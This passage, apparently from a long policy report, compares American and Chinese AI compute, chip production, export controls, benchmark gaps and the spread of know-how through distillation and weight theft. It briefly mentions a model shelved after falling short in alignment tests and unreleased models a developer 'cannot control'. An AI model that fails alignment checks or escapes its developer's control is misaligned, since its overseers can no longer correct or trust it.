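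Cheap power also makes up for some of the weakness of Chinese chips, which use more electricity for the same calculation. American firms have better chips but less spare power, and more efficient chips can partly make up for the shortage. Nvidia says its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous one. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) counts gas turbine makers as part of the AI supply chain, alongside chip designers and cloud companies. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough power through 2028.

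Buildings are an even smaller problem. Pinsker Centre's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an opinion piece, describes a planned $37 billion investment in a 760-acre "data island" at Wuhu and larger energy subsidies for data centres. China's existing data centres are often partly idle, so a national programme would find it harder to get enough good chips than to build the halls to house them.

As Chan told Congress, a lack of capital holds Chinese laboratories back today, in addition to export controls. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI facilities in 2025, more than Alibaba plans to spend in three years. The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips that year, and that export controls raised their compute costs by around 60%. Together, these estimates imply that they were getting about one-sixth as much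 compute.

The Chinese government could fix the shortage of money in months, but it would soon run out of chips to buy. At $20,000 each, a plausible price for Huawei's best chip, the company's entire 2026 output would cost $30 billion. The Bank of China's lending programme for AI and related industries is worth nearly that much a year. Beijing could therefore afford every chip Huawei makes, but buying them all would not increase production much in 2027. Extra money would help most if it covered losses at inefficient factories, which could then keep making chips that no commercial firm would find worth producing.

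Access to chips partly determines where AI researchers work. In *America and China*, an essay in the Hoover Institution's magazine Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang writes that Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay, talented colleagues and access to much more compute. Beijing could match the pay but can't yet offer as much compute.

The AI Futures Project's view that two to four times as much talent would barely help China seems too dismissive. In its model, a thousandfold increase in the research workforce speeds up progress 25 times. That is about ten doublings, so if each doubling sped up research by the same proportion, twice the talent would make research 38% faster and four times would make it almost twice as fast. But the fourfold figure comes from comparing the two countries' populations, and nobody has shown that China has four times as many people capable of frontier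 research.

### How much compute each country has

Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute range from 3:1 to more than 25:1, mainly because analysts count different things.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expected the United States to have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. This threefold lead does not account for differences in how powerful the chips are, and CSIS says the gap in computing power is larger. Wang, who adjusts for these differences, puts the lead at roughly seven to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, puts it at nine to one. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, puts it at about eight to one nationwide and about ten to one between the five largest developers on each side.

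The gap between individual laboratories is less certain. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which is hard to reconcile with the ten-to-one ratio for the top five. If he is right, American compute is more scattered than Chinese compute, and the leading laboratories are closer in compute than the two countries are overall. He also thinks that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times faster, because laboratories can't split every research problem into experiments that run at the same time.

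The gap in compute production is much wider than the gap in existing compute. Nvidia makes about 25 times as much compute a year as Huawei, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still mainly use Nvidia chips. The national ratio of eight to one in existing compute therefore depends on China's past and present supply of foreign chips. If that supply stopped, the American lead would grow each year as China's old chips wore out and the United States added new ones.

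### Huawei against Nvidia

The research group Epoch AI published the most detailed comparison of the two companies in September 2026. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by that chip's processing power relative to an H100. Its estimate for Huawei in 2026 depends heavily on where the company gets its memory.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory made in China |
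| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory made in China |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The Ascend 950 chips each do about half as much work as an H100. The total implies that the older 910C does about four-fifths as much, probably because Huawei built it from larger pieces of silicon. Together, Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, each equal to nearly four H100s on average, or 23 million H100s in total. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range.

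David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in June 2026, cites an even lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which calculated that Huawei would make only 1 to 2% as much advanced compute as the United States that year.

Huawei's position is worse than these figures show, because they leave out software. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, is years ahead of Huawei's equivalent. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, than on processing power. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can write an answer, and Huawei's 950DT may equal Nvidia's current B300 in bandwidth per dollar.

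Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its new SuperPoD system links 8,192 chips, whereas a standard Nvidia rack links 72. But every chip in the Nvidia rack can exchange data with every other at full speed. In Huawei's system, distant chips share connections that can become congested, so performance depends on whether programmers can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI thinks such systems could narrow the gap for some kinds of model, but sees too little evidence from real use to say by how much.

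*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same research, forecasts that Huawei will stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total output. Huawei's best chip in 2026 is half as powerful as a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the performance of an Nvidia chip from late 2024.

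A constant four-year lag can still mean a growing gap in computing power, because chips improve so much each year. Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as powerful as Huawei's today and should be about 17.5 times as powerful in 2027.

Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has moved the planned date for the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months. Huawei also admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. Somala and Bye knew about the faster timetable when they wrote their summary, but still thought Huawei would almost certainly not catch up by 2030.

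### Lithography, yield and memory

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it has to make Huawei's chips on older machines, printing the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds another chance of error.

SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chip fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this roughly two-to-one advantage to last through 2030 because both companies will keep improving.

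Huawei could get round the limit by making bigger chips, but bigger chips reduce the yield, which is the share that works. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips at once, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. If *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area, the share of chips without a defect is roughly:

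yield = e^(−D × A)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would work.

This is probably why Huawei reduced the size of the pieces of silicon in its new chip from 665 to about 400 square millimetres. By the same formula, this would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. SMIC's real defect rate is not public, and the true yields may be better because manufacturers can often sell a chip with a faulty section switched off.

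Even with poor yields, SMIC has room to make more processors. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives a projection that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies (single pieces of silicon) a year if it made nothing else. The state could order SMIC to put Ascend first, which would leave less capacity for chips for phones and other products.

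But most of those processors would then have no suitable memory. Advanced AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks in late 2024, just before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

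China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is now expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects the number of wafers it uses for HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Other Chinese chip designers will want a share, so Epoch AI assumes Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's supply at first and 65% by 2028.

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power Huawei could produce using only Chinese-made HBM, leaving out foreign and substitute memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese factories and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which makes the total gap nearly 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory, but it will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte because its processors will have improved faster than Huawei's. The total gap will therefore shrink only to about 100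 times, and Huawei will make around a million H100-equivalents that year.

China's outlook for 2030 is better, at least in absolute terms. On optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but between half and three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output, and enough to build and run very capable systems. If a strategically important capability requires only a fixed amount of compute, China could have that amount by 2030 without catching up with the United States.

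Huawei's main hope of catching up after that is to stack processors vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This suits China because its firms have decades of experience in packaging chips, and American controls do not cover most of the machines for bonding the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market in one type of bonding machine, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year.

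Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both layers have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of double-layered phone chips would work, but only about 1% of very large AI chips would. Huawei plans to practise on phones before using the method in AI chips from 2030. Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser chips two years earlier.

### What pooling would gain

Since new chips will take years, the fastest way for Beijing to strengthen a frontier project would be to take chips from other users. The best-known calculation of what this could achieve comes from the AI Futures Project and is based on estimates for 2024. In the Project's scenario, China has 15% of the world's advanced compute, and Beijing gathers two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world total, into one national effort. American compute stays scattered, but the leading American company grows until it has 15 to 20% of the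 world total, which is 1.5 to 2 times as much as the whole Chinese project.

Those figures assume that the United States has five times as much compute as China. The more recent estimate is eight to one. At that ratio, pooling would help China less, because an American developer with 12.5% of US compute would have as much as a project that pooled every AI chip in China.

At least one company probably has that much already. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of world compute, a fifth of the American share. If Google still has a fifth, it has 1.6 times as much compute as all of China and 2.4 times as much as a Chinese project with two-thirds of the country's chips would have, though Google doesn't use all of its compute for AI. The same estimates put OpenAI's share at between 7% and 13% of the American total, so if China pooled all its compute, it would have roughly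 as much as OpenAI or more.

Pooling would still help a Chinese laboratory greatly. The AI Futures Project estimates that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute, so a project with 10% would have ten times as much. Astral Codex Ten reckons that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years of progress. By this rough rule of thumb, pooling could move China's best laboratory forward by a year or more. Beijing could do this only once, because afterwards no other Chinese chips would be left to take.

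In practice the gain would be smaller. China's chips include several generations of Huawei and Nvidia products, which run different software and are spread across many sites. A national project could train its main model at a few large sites and use the others for smaller experiments, but it couldn't run all the chips as one machine. Chinese firms also use some compute in foreign data centres, and Beijing can't order the owners to hand it over.

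If the state took two-thirds of the country's compute, everyone else would be left with a third of what they have now. Alibaba and ByteDance would lose cloud customers and the income that pays for their research. Factories, hospitals and government offices would have trouble running the AI services they are supposed to adopt under the AI Plus programme. Parrack calculates that if China devoted only half its compute to research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left over for everything else as China.

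Chinese AI companies may have little spare capacity for the state to take. A reader commenting on an Asia Society article says that DeepSeek has limited developers' use of its models for months, and that Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, has restricted new sign-ups. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what Huawei says about its own shortages.

### Chips from abroad

Foreign chips could increase China's computing power much sooner than its own factories could. Washington now allows Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 and better memory. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. If each H200 is counted as one H100, those sales would provide more than three times the computing power of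 Huawei's output this year.

So far China has bought few of these chips. According to the same reader's comment, ten approved Chinese firms had received no H200s by mid-2026 because Beijing had told buyers to wait, which fits Bessent's remark about a lack of orders. Beijing would probably let them buy if it decided to mobilise, since no other source could supply so many good chips within months. But an open Chinese drive for the frontier would also give Washington its best reason to stop the sales, so China might no longer be able to get the chips it had turned down.

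Sales of more advanced chips would matter even more. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's current design, the ratio would fall below four. Donald Trump refused in trade talks to allow those sales.

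Smuggling has helped China mostly through large purchases made before officials closed a gap in the rules. Epoch AI says Huawei used a shell company to buy about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Without these dies, Huawei would have made far fewer chips in 2024 and 2025.

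It would be hard to repeat this on a scale that mattered. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. This would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's, but it would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls it implausible.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, though an American rule restricting such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Another part of the rule makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers that Washington has not approved.

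Enforcement is less certain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. It summarises reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the agency in charge. The department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on its trade blacklist only in late November, after the affair had become public.

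Rhodium Group estimates how much these choices could matter by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell H200s. The table also shows what each result would mean for a Chinese project that pooled all the compute available to Chinese firms.

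| Scenario | US compute for each unit available to China | Share of US compute that would match full Chinese pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for late 2026 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Strict controls, 2027 | 12 | 8% |
| Strict controls, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 17 | 6% |
| Strict controls, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 5 | 20% |
| Looser controls, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 5 | 20% |
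| Looser controls, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 3 | 33% |

In the last case, an American company would need a third of American compute to match a Chinese national project, so Washington might have to pool chips too. With strict controls in 2027, a company with one-twelfth of American compute could match the Chinese project on its own.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

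Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang argues that tighter export controls push China to develop its own chips faster, and that the United States would do better to keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips. Nvidia would profit from sales to China, but Huawei's account partly supports his argument. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei executive Eric Xu said the controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete.

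The export controls have increased China's effort and brought Huawei customers. Chinese laboratories that can't buy enough Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its software and later designs. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make Huawei's chips more competitive than their specifications suggest, although the laboratories still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

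Selling China more American chips might not reduce its effort to make its own. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, years before the broad US export controls, and it has discouraged firms from buying H200s that Washington is willing to sell. Because it is doing this to protect its own chip industry, it is unlikely to let that industry decline if more American chips become available.

The objection is also stronger against bans on selling finished chips, which give Huawei a protected market, than against bans on selling HBM and lithography machines. The latter make it harder for Huawei to supply that market, because money and determination can't quickly replace the missing equipment. Lifting them would speed up Chinese self-sufficiency far more directly than keeping them. The United States could, in theory, sell chips while withholding the machines, which is close to what supporters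 of H200 sales want.

The drawback of that policy would be the compute China gained in the meantime. Suppose the controls led to half of the million H100-equivalents that Huawei could make with Chinese memory in 2028, or 500,000. Selling China three million H200s would provide six times as much compute, and much sooner. American firms would also lose out, because they already have trouble getting enough chips, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out.

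Even if Huang is entirely right that strict controls would lead to strong Chinese production by 2030 and looser ones would leave it weak, the United States would have about five times as much compute as China in either case, according to Rhodium Group's scenarios. With strict controls, it would also have had a larger lead in the years before 2030. On these numbers, Huang's objection gives Washington little reason to loosen the controls if it cares mainly about its lead up to 2030. The objection is stronger for the 2030s, because a China that made its own chips and machines would no longer need American permission to expand.

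## How far behind Chinese models are, and how know-how spreads

For most of 2026, the best Chinese models were probably about six months behind the best public American ones. That is a small gap for a country with about an eighth of the American compute. Chinese laboratories seem to make up for some of the missing compute by learning from American laboratories, and by late 2026 Washington and the American laboratories were making this harder. If they succeed, a late Chinese push would start further behind than China is today.

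### Why measurements disagree

Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures the gap by comparing the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same level. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Small differences in score can greatly change the estimated gap. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March 2025, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it four months later with 145.3. But OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was still below that in December, at 144.6. China was four months behind by the first comparison and more than seven by the second, even though the scores of o3 and Qwen3 differ by less than the margin of error.

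Other analysts compare scores directly and report the gap as a percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. Percentages like these shrink as the leading models approach full marks. If one model answers 97% of questions correctly and another 94%, they are three points apart, but the weaker one makes twice as many mistakes.

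User preference rankings, such as those of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), also tend to make models look close in ability. Many users' requests are easy enough for both models being compared, so style and layout can decide the vote.

Government tests usually find a larger gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model to date but still behind the leading American models. The following spring CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

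The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, which can raise a model's score more than it improves the model's other work.

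Long tasks probably show the largest differences between American and Chinese models, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps will finish a 100-step job 37% of the time. If the rate is 2%, it will finish 13% of the time. The research group METR measures the length of task a model can complete about half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In April 2026 Chan told Congress that American models had a clear lead across many kinds of test, including long tasks that models carry out on their own.

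### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.4

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its early results looked like a Chinese breakthrough. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it also beat Fable 5 and Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, and the headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

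Kimi K3 did worse on harder tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking. It was much worse at writing working attacks than at ordinary benchmarks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, noticed some brittleness and suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the tests. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall.

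In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. Moonshot had reported all its scores at maximum effort, which typically uses many more tokens (pieces of text) than Fable or Sol use in similar tests. thezvi also thought Moonshot was closer to the Americans in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, than in the much larger first stage of training. The six-month estimate is a judgement, but it fits the government tests much better than an estimate of a couple of weeks.

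GLM-5.4, which Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released on 23 November, is harder to rank. Zhipu built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3 has, and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, Zhipu has found a way to save scarce chips. But GLM-5.4 was also a stopgap, because Zhipu's larger model, GLM-5.5, was late.

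### The estimates in order

In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a study by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

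| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Early 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | Open models and the frontier | 6 to 10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models | 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models | 4 months |
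| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| By mid-2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | Open models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | thezvi | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier | About 6 months, at least 4 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open models and the American frontier | 4 months |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors | Could reach 9 months |

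The table shows no steady trend. Several rows compare open models with closed ones, which is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. The nine-month figure is a warning about what could happen, so it does not show that the gap had widened by November. Still, estimates above six months were common well before then. Axios notes that until Kimi K3 appeared, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months.

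### What the public gap leaves out

All these estimates compare only models that outsiders can test. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warning early in 2026 that the gap "may in fact be widening", because American companies had many unreleased models. Tang would like more chips, so he has a reason to stress the gap, but he was also playing down his own company's success, which makes the warning more credible. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones.

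Claude Mythos shows how much difference this can make. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months before it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June 2026. Kimi K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5 but more than three months after the Mythos announcement, so counting from the public release would have missed two months of the American lead.

Safety problems can also hold back American releases. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. During such a delay, Chinese laboratories can narrow the gap between released models while the gap between the models each side has built stays the same or grows.

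Not every unreleased American model should count fully toward the American lead, because a developer may get little use from a model it cannot control. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, and Anthropic says that some now keep their best ones proprietary. But Chinese laboratories have fewer chips to build a large hidden lead.

### How know-how reaches a follower

**Published papers** explain ideas in enough detail for others to try them. Google described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a 2017 paper. Papers usually leave out the data, the failed experiments and the practical tricks that make a very large training run work. American companies can publish less, and already do, but they can't withdraw what they have already published. Published research matters more to China than to the United States, because companies with a lot of compute have made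 many of the biggest discoveries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives scaling laws (rules for how models improve with size) and reasoning models as examples from OpenAI and Google.

A follower can run, modify and study **open-weight models**, though often without the training data or the full training method. Chinese laboratories can also learn from each other's open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. It argues that this openness helps China stay near the frontier with limited compute. American companies can keep their weights private, but Washington has no way to stop Chinese companies from sharing theirs. A late state programme could therefore start from the best Chinese open model and skip years of work.

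**Staff** who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which ideas failed and how to rescue a failing training run, but they can't take the chips. This movement of staff currently favours the United States. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, and that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. If Washington restricted visas to protect secrets, some of these researchers would take what they know back to China.

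**Theft of model weights** would transfer the most at once. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would have the same model as its owner, but would lack the data and methods needed to build the next one, so without further thefts the old lag would gradually return. The thief might also lack the chips to run the stolen model for many users. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek has too few chips to offer even its own V4 Pro to most customers. Better security makes theft harder, but no company can rule out theft by a determined spy agency or a disloyal employee.

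**Once a follower knows that something works**, it knows where to spend its effort. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that its o1 model did much better at mathematics and programming when it reasoned at length before answering, but kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, and published its method. A follower still needs good researchers and enough compute for experiments to work out the method. The leader can keep followers from learning that something works only by hiding its success, which means giving up most of the customers.

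Distillation transfers particular skills cheaply. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In a typical case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. They needed to pay for each answer only once.

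Distillation does not give the weaker model all of the stronger one's abilities, and the developer still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. American companies can watch for suspicious accounts and hide their models' reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answer alone because it shows each step. But they can't completely prevent distillation while they sell access to the public, because customers can save the answers and pass them on.

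### The 2026 crackdown on distillation

American companies began complaining loudly about distillation early in 2026, and the government joined them in April. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critical Chinese account, lists a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress, and an arrangement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to coordinate defences. In July, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had made new threats over alleged theft of intellectual property.

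That month US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. The regulators said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft, but made no firm promise. In September the US government publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and that OpenAI said users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning.

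By November the defences seemed to be having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites anonymous sources saying that Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The new American rule on renting chips abroad might push the model into 2027. Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips, and if it lost them all, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has also delayed its next model, and attributes the delay to the chip controls.

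Moonshot has meanwhile begun to distil models from Google and Meta, even though Google was already part of the joint effort against distillation. The crackdown is weak because a Chinese laboratory needs only one good model to learn from. To stop distillation, every American company with a near-frontier model would have to defend it about equally well.

It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The delay to GLM-5.5 is some evidence for the official's view, since Zhipu was already running late when the rental rule took effect on 19 November. But the claim that safeguards against distillation contributed to the delay comes from one anonymous source, who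 called them only a partial cause, and large training runs often overrun anyway.

### From a shortage of chips to a lag in months

A simple formula gives the lag one would expect from the difference in compute alone. It uses effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose that both countries use the same methods, that the United States has *R* times as much compute as China, and that effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year on both sides. China reaches today's American level once its effective compute has grown *R* times. If this takes *t* years, then G^t = R, so:

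lag in years = ln(R) / ln(G)

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better methods alone improve efficiency about sixfold a year. If the compute used for leading models also triples each year, *G* is 6 × 3, or 18. The ratios below come from the estimates and scenarios in the previous section.

| Compute ratio (R) | Lag if G = 6 | Lag if G = 18 |
|---|---|---|
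| 3.5, between leading laboratories, by Parrack's estimate | 8 months | 5 months |
| 8, between the two countries | 14 months | 9 months |
| 10, between the five largest developers on each side | 15 months | 10 months |
| 17, between the two countries in 2030, with strict controls and weak Chinese chip production | 19 months | 12 months |

With a tenfold compute ratio, the expected lag is four to nine months longer than the observed six months. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 gives about the lag that testers find, so distillation isn't needed to explain it. Determining how much Chinese laboratories depend on American know-how therefore requires a better estimate of each laboratory's compute.

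Estimates for individual models suggest that Chinese laboratories get more from their chips than the formula implies. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4.2 × 10^24 calculations and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Under the formula, that ratio of about 16 would mean a lag of 11 to 18 months. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released less than eight months earlier.

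Distillation could account for this, but so could good engineering or tuning to the benchmarks. A follower also saves compute because it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Some Chinese laboratories also have more compute than national figures indicate, because they rent it abroad or obtain smuggled chips. US officials assert that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to CFR.

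The real gap may also be larger than the observed one. If American companies typically finish a model two months before the public sees it, as with Mythos and Fable 5, the real gap is about eight months. That is close to the nine or ten months the formula gives for fast growth and a ratio of eight or ten.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Chinese laboratories could then catch up only as fast as their homegrown abilities allowed, because there would be fewer new American advances to copy. The same applies to a late start. If the state gave one laboratory ten times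 as much compute, the formula suggests a gain of 10 to 15 months, which would more than cover today's public gap. If American companies cut off distillation or kept their best models to themselves at the same time, some of that gain would go towards replacing what the laboratory could no longer copy.

Faster progress shortens the lag in months without bringing the two countries any closer in capability. Six months of progress multiplies effective compute by 2.4 if it grows 6-fold a year (*G* = 6), but by 4.2 if it grows 18-fold (*G* = 18). thezvi writes of Kimi K3 that China is fewer months behind than before but "the months are denser now". If AI begins to do much of the research on its successors, a six-month lag could mean a much larger gap in capability.

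## What earlier technologies show about early leads

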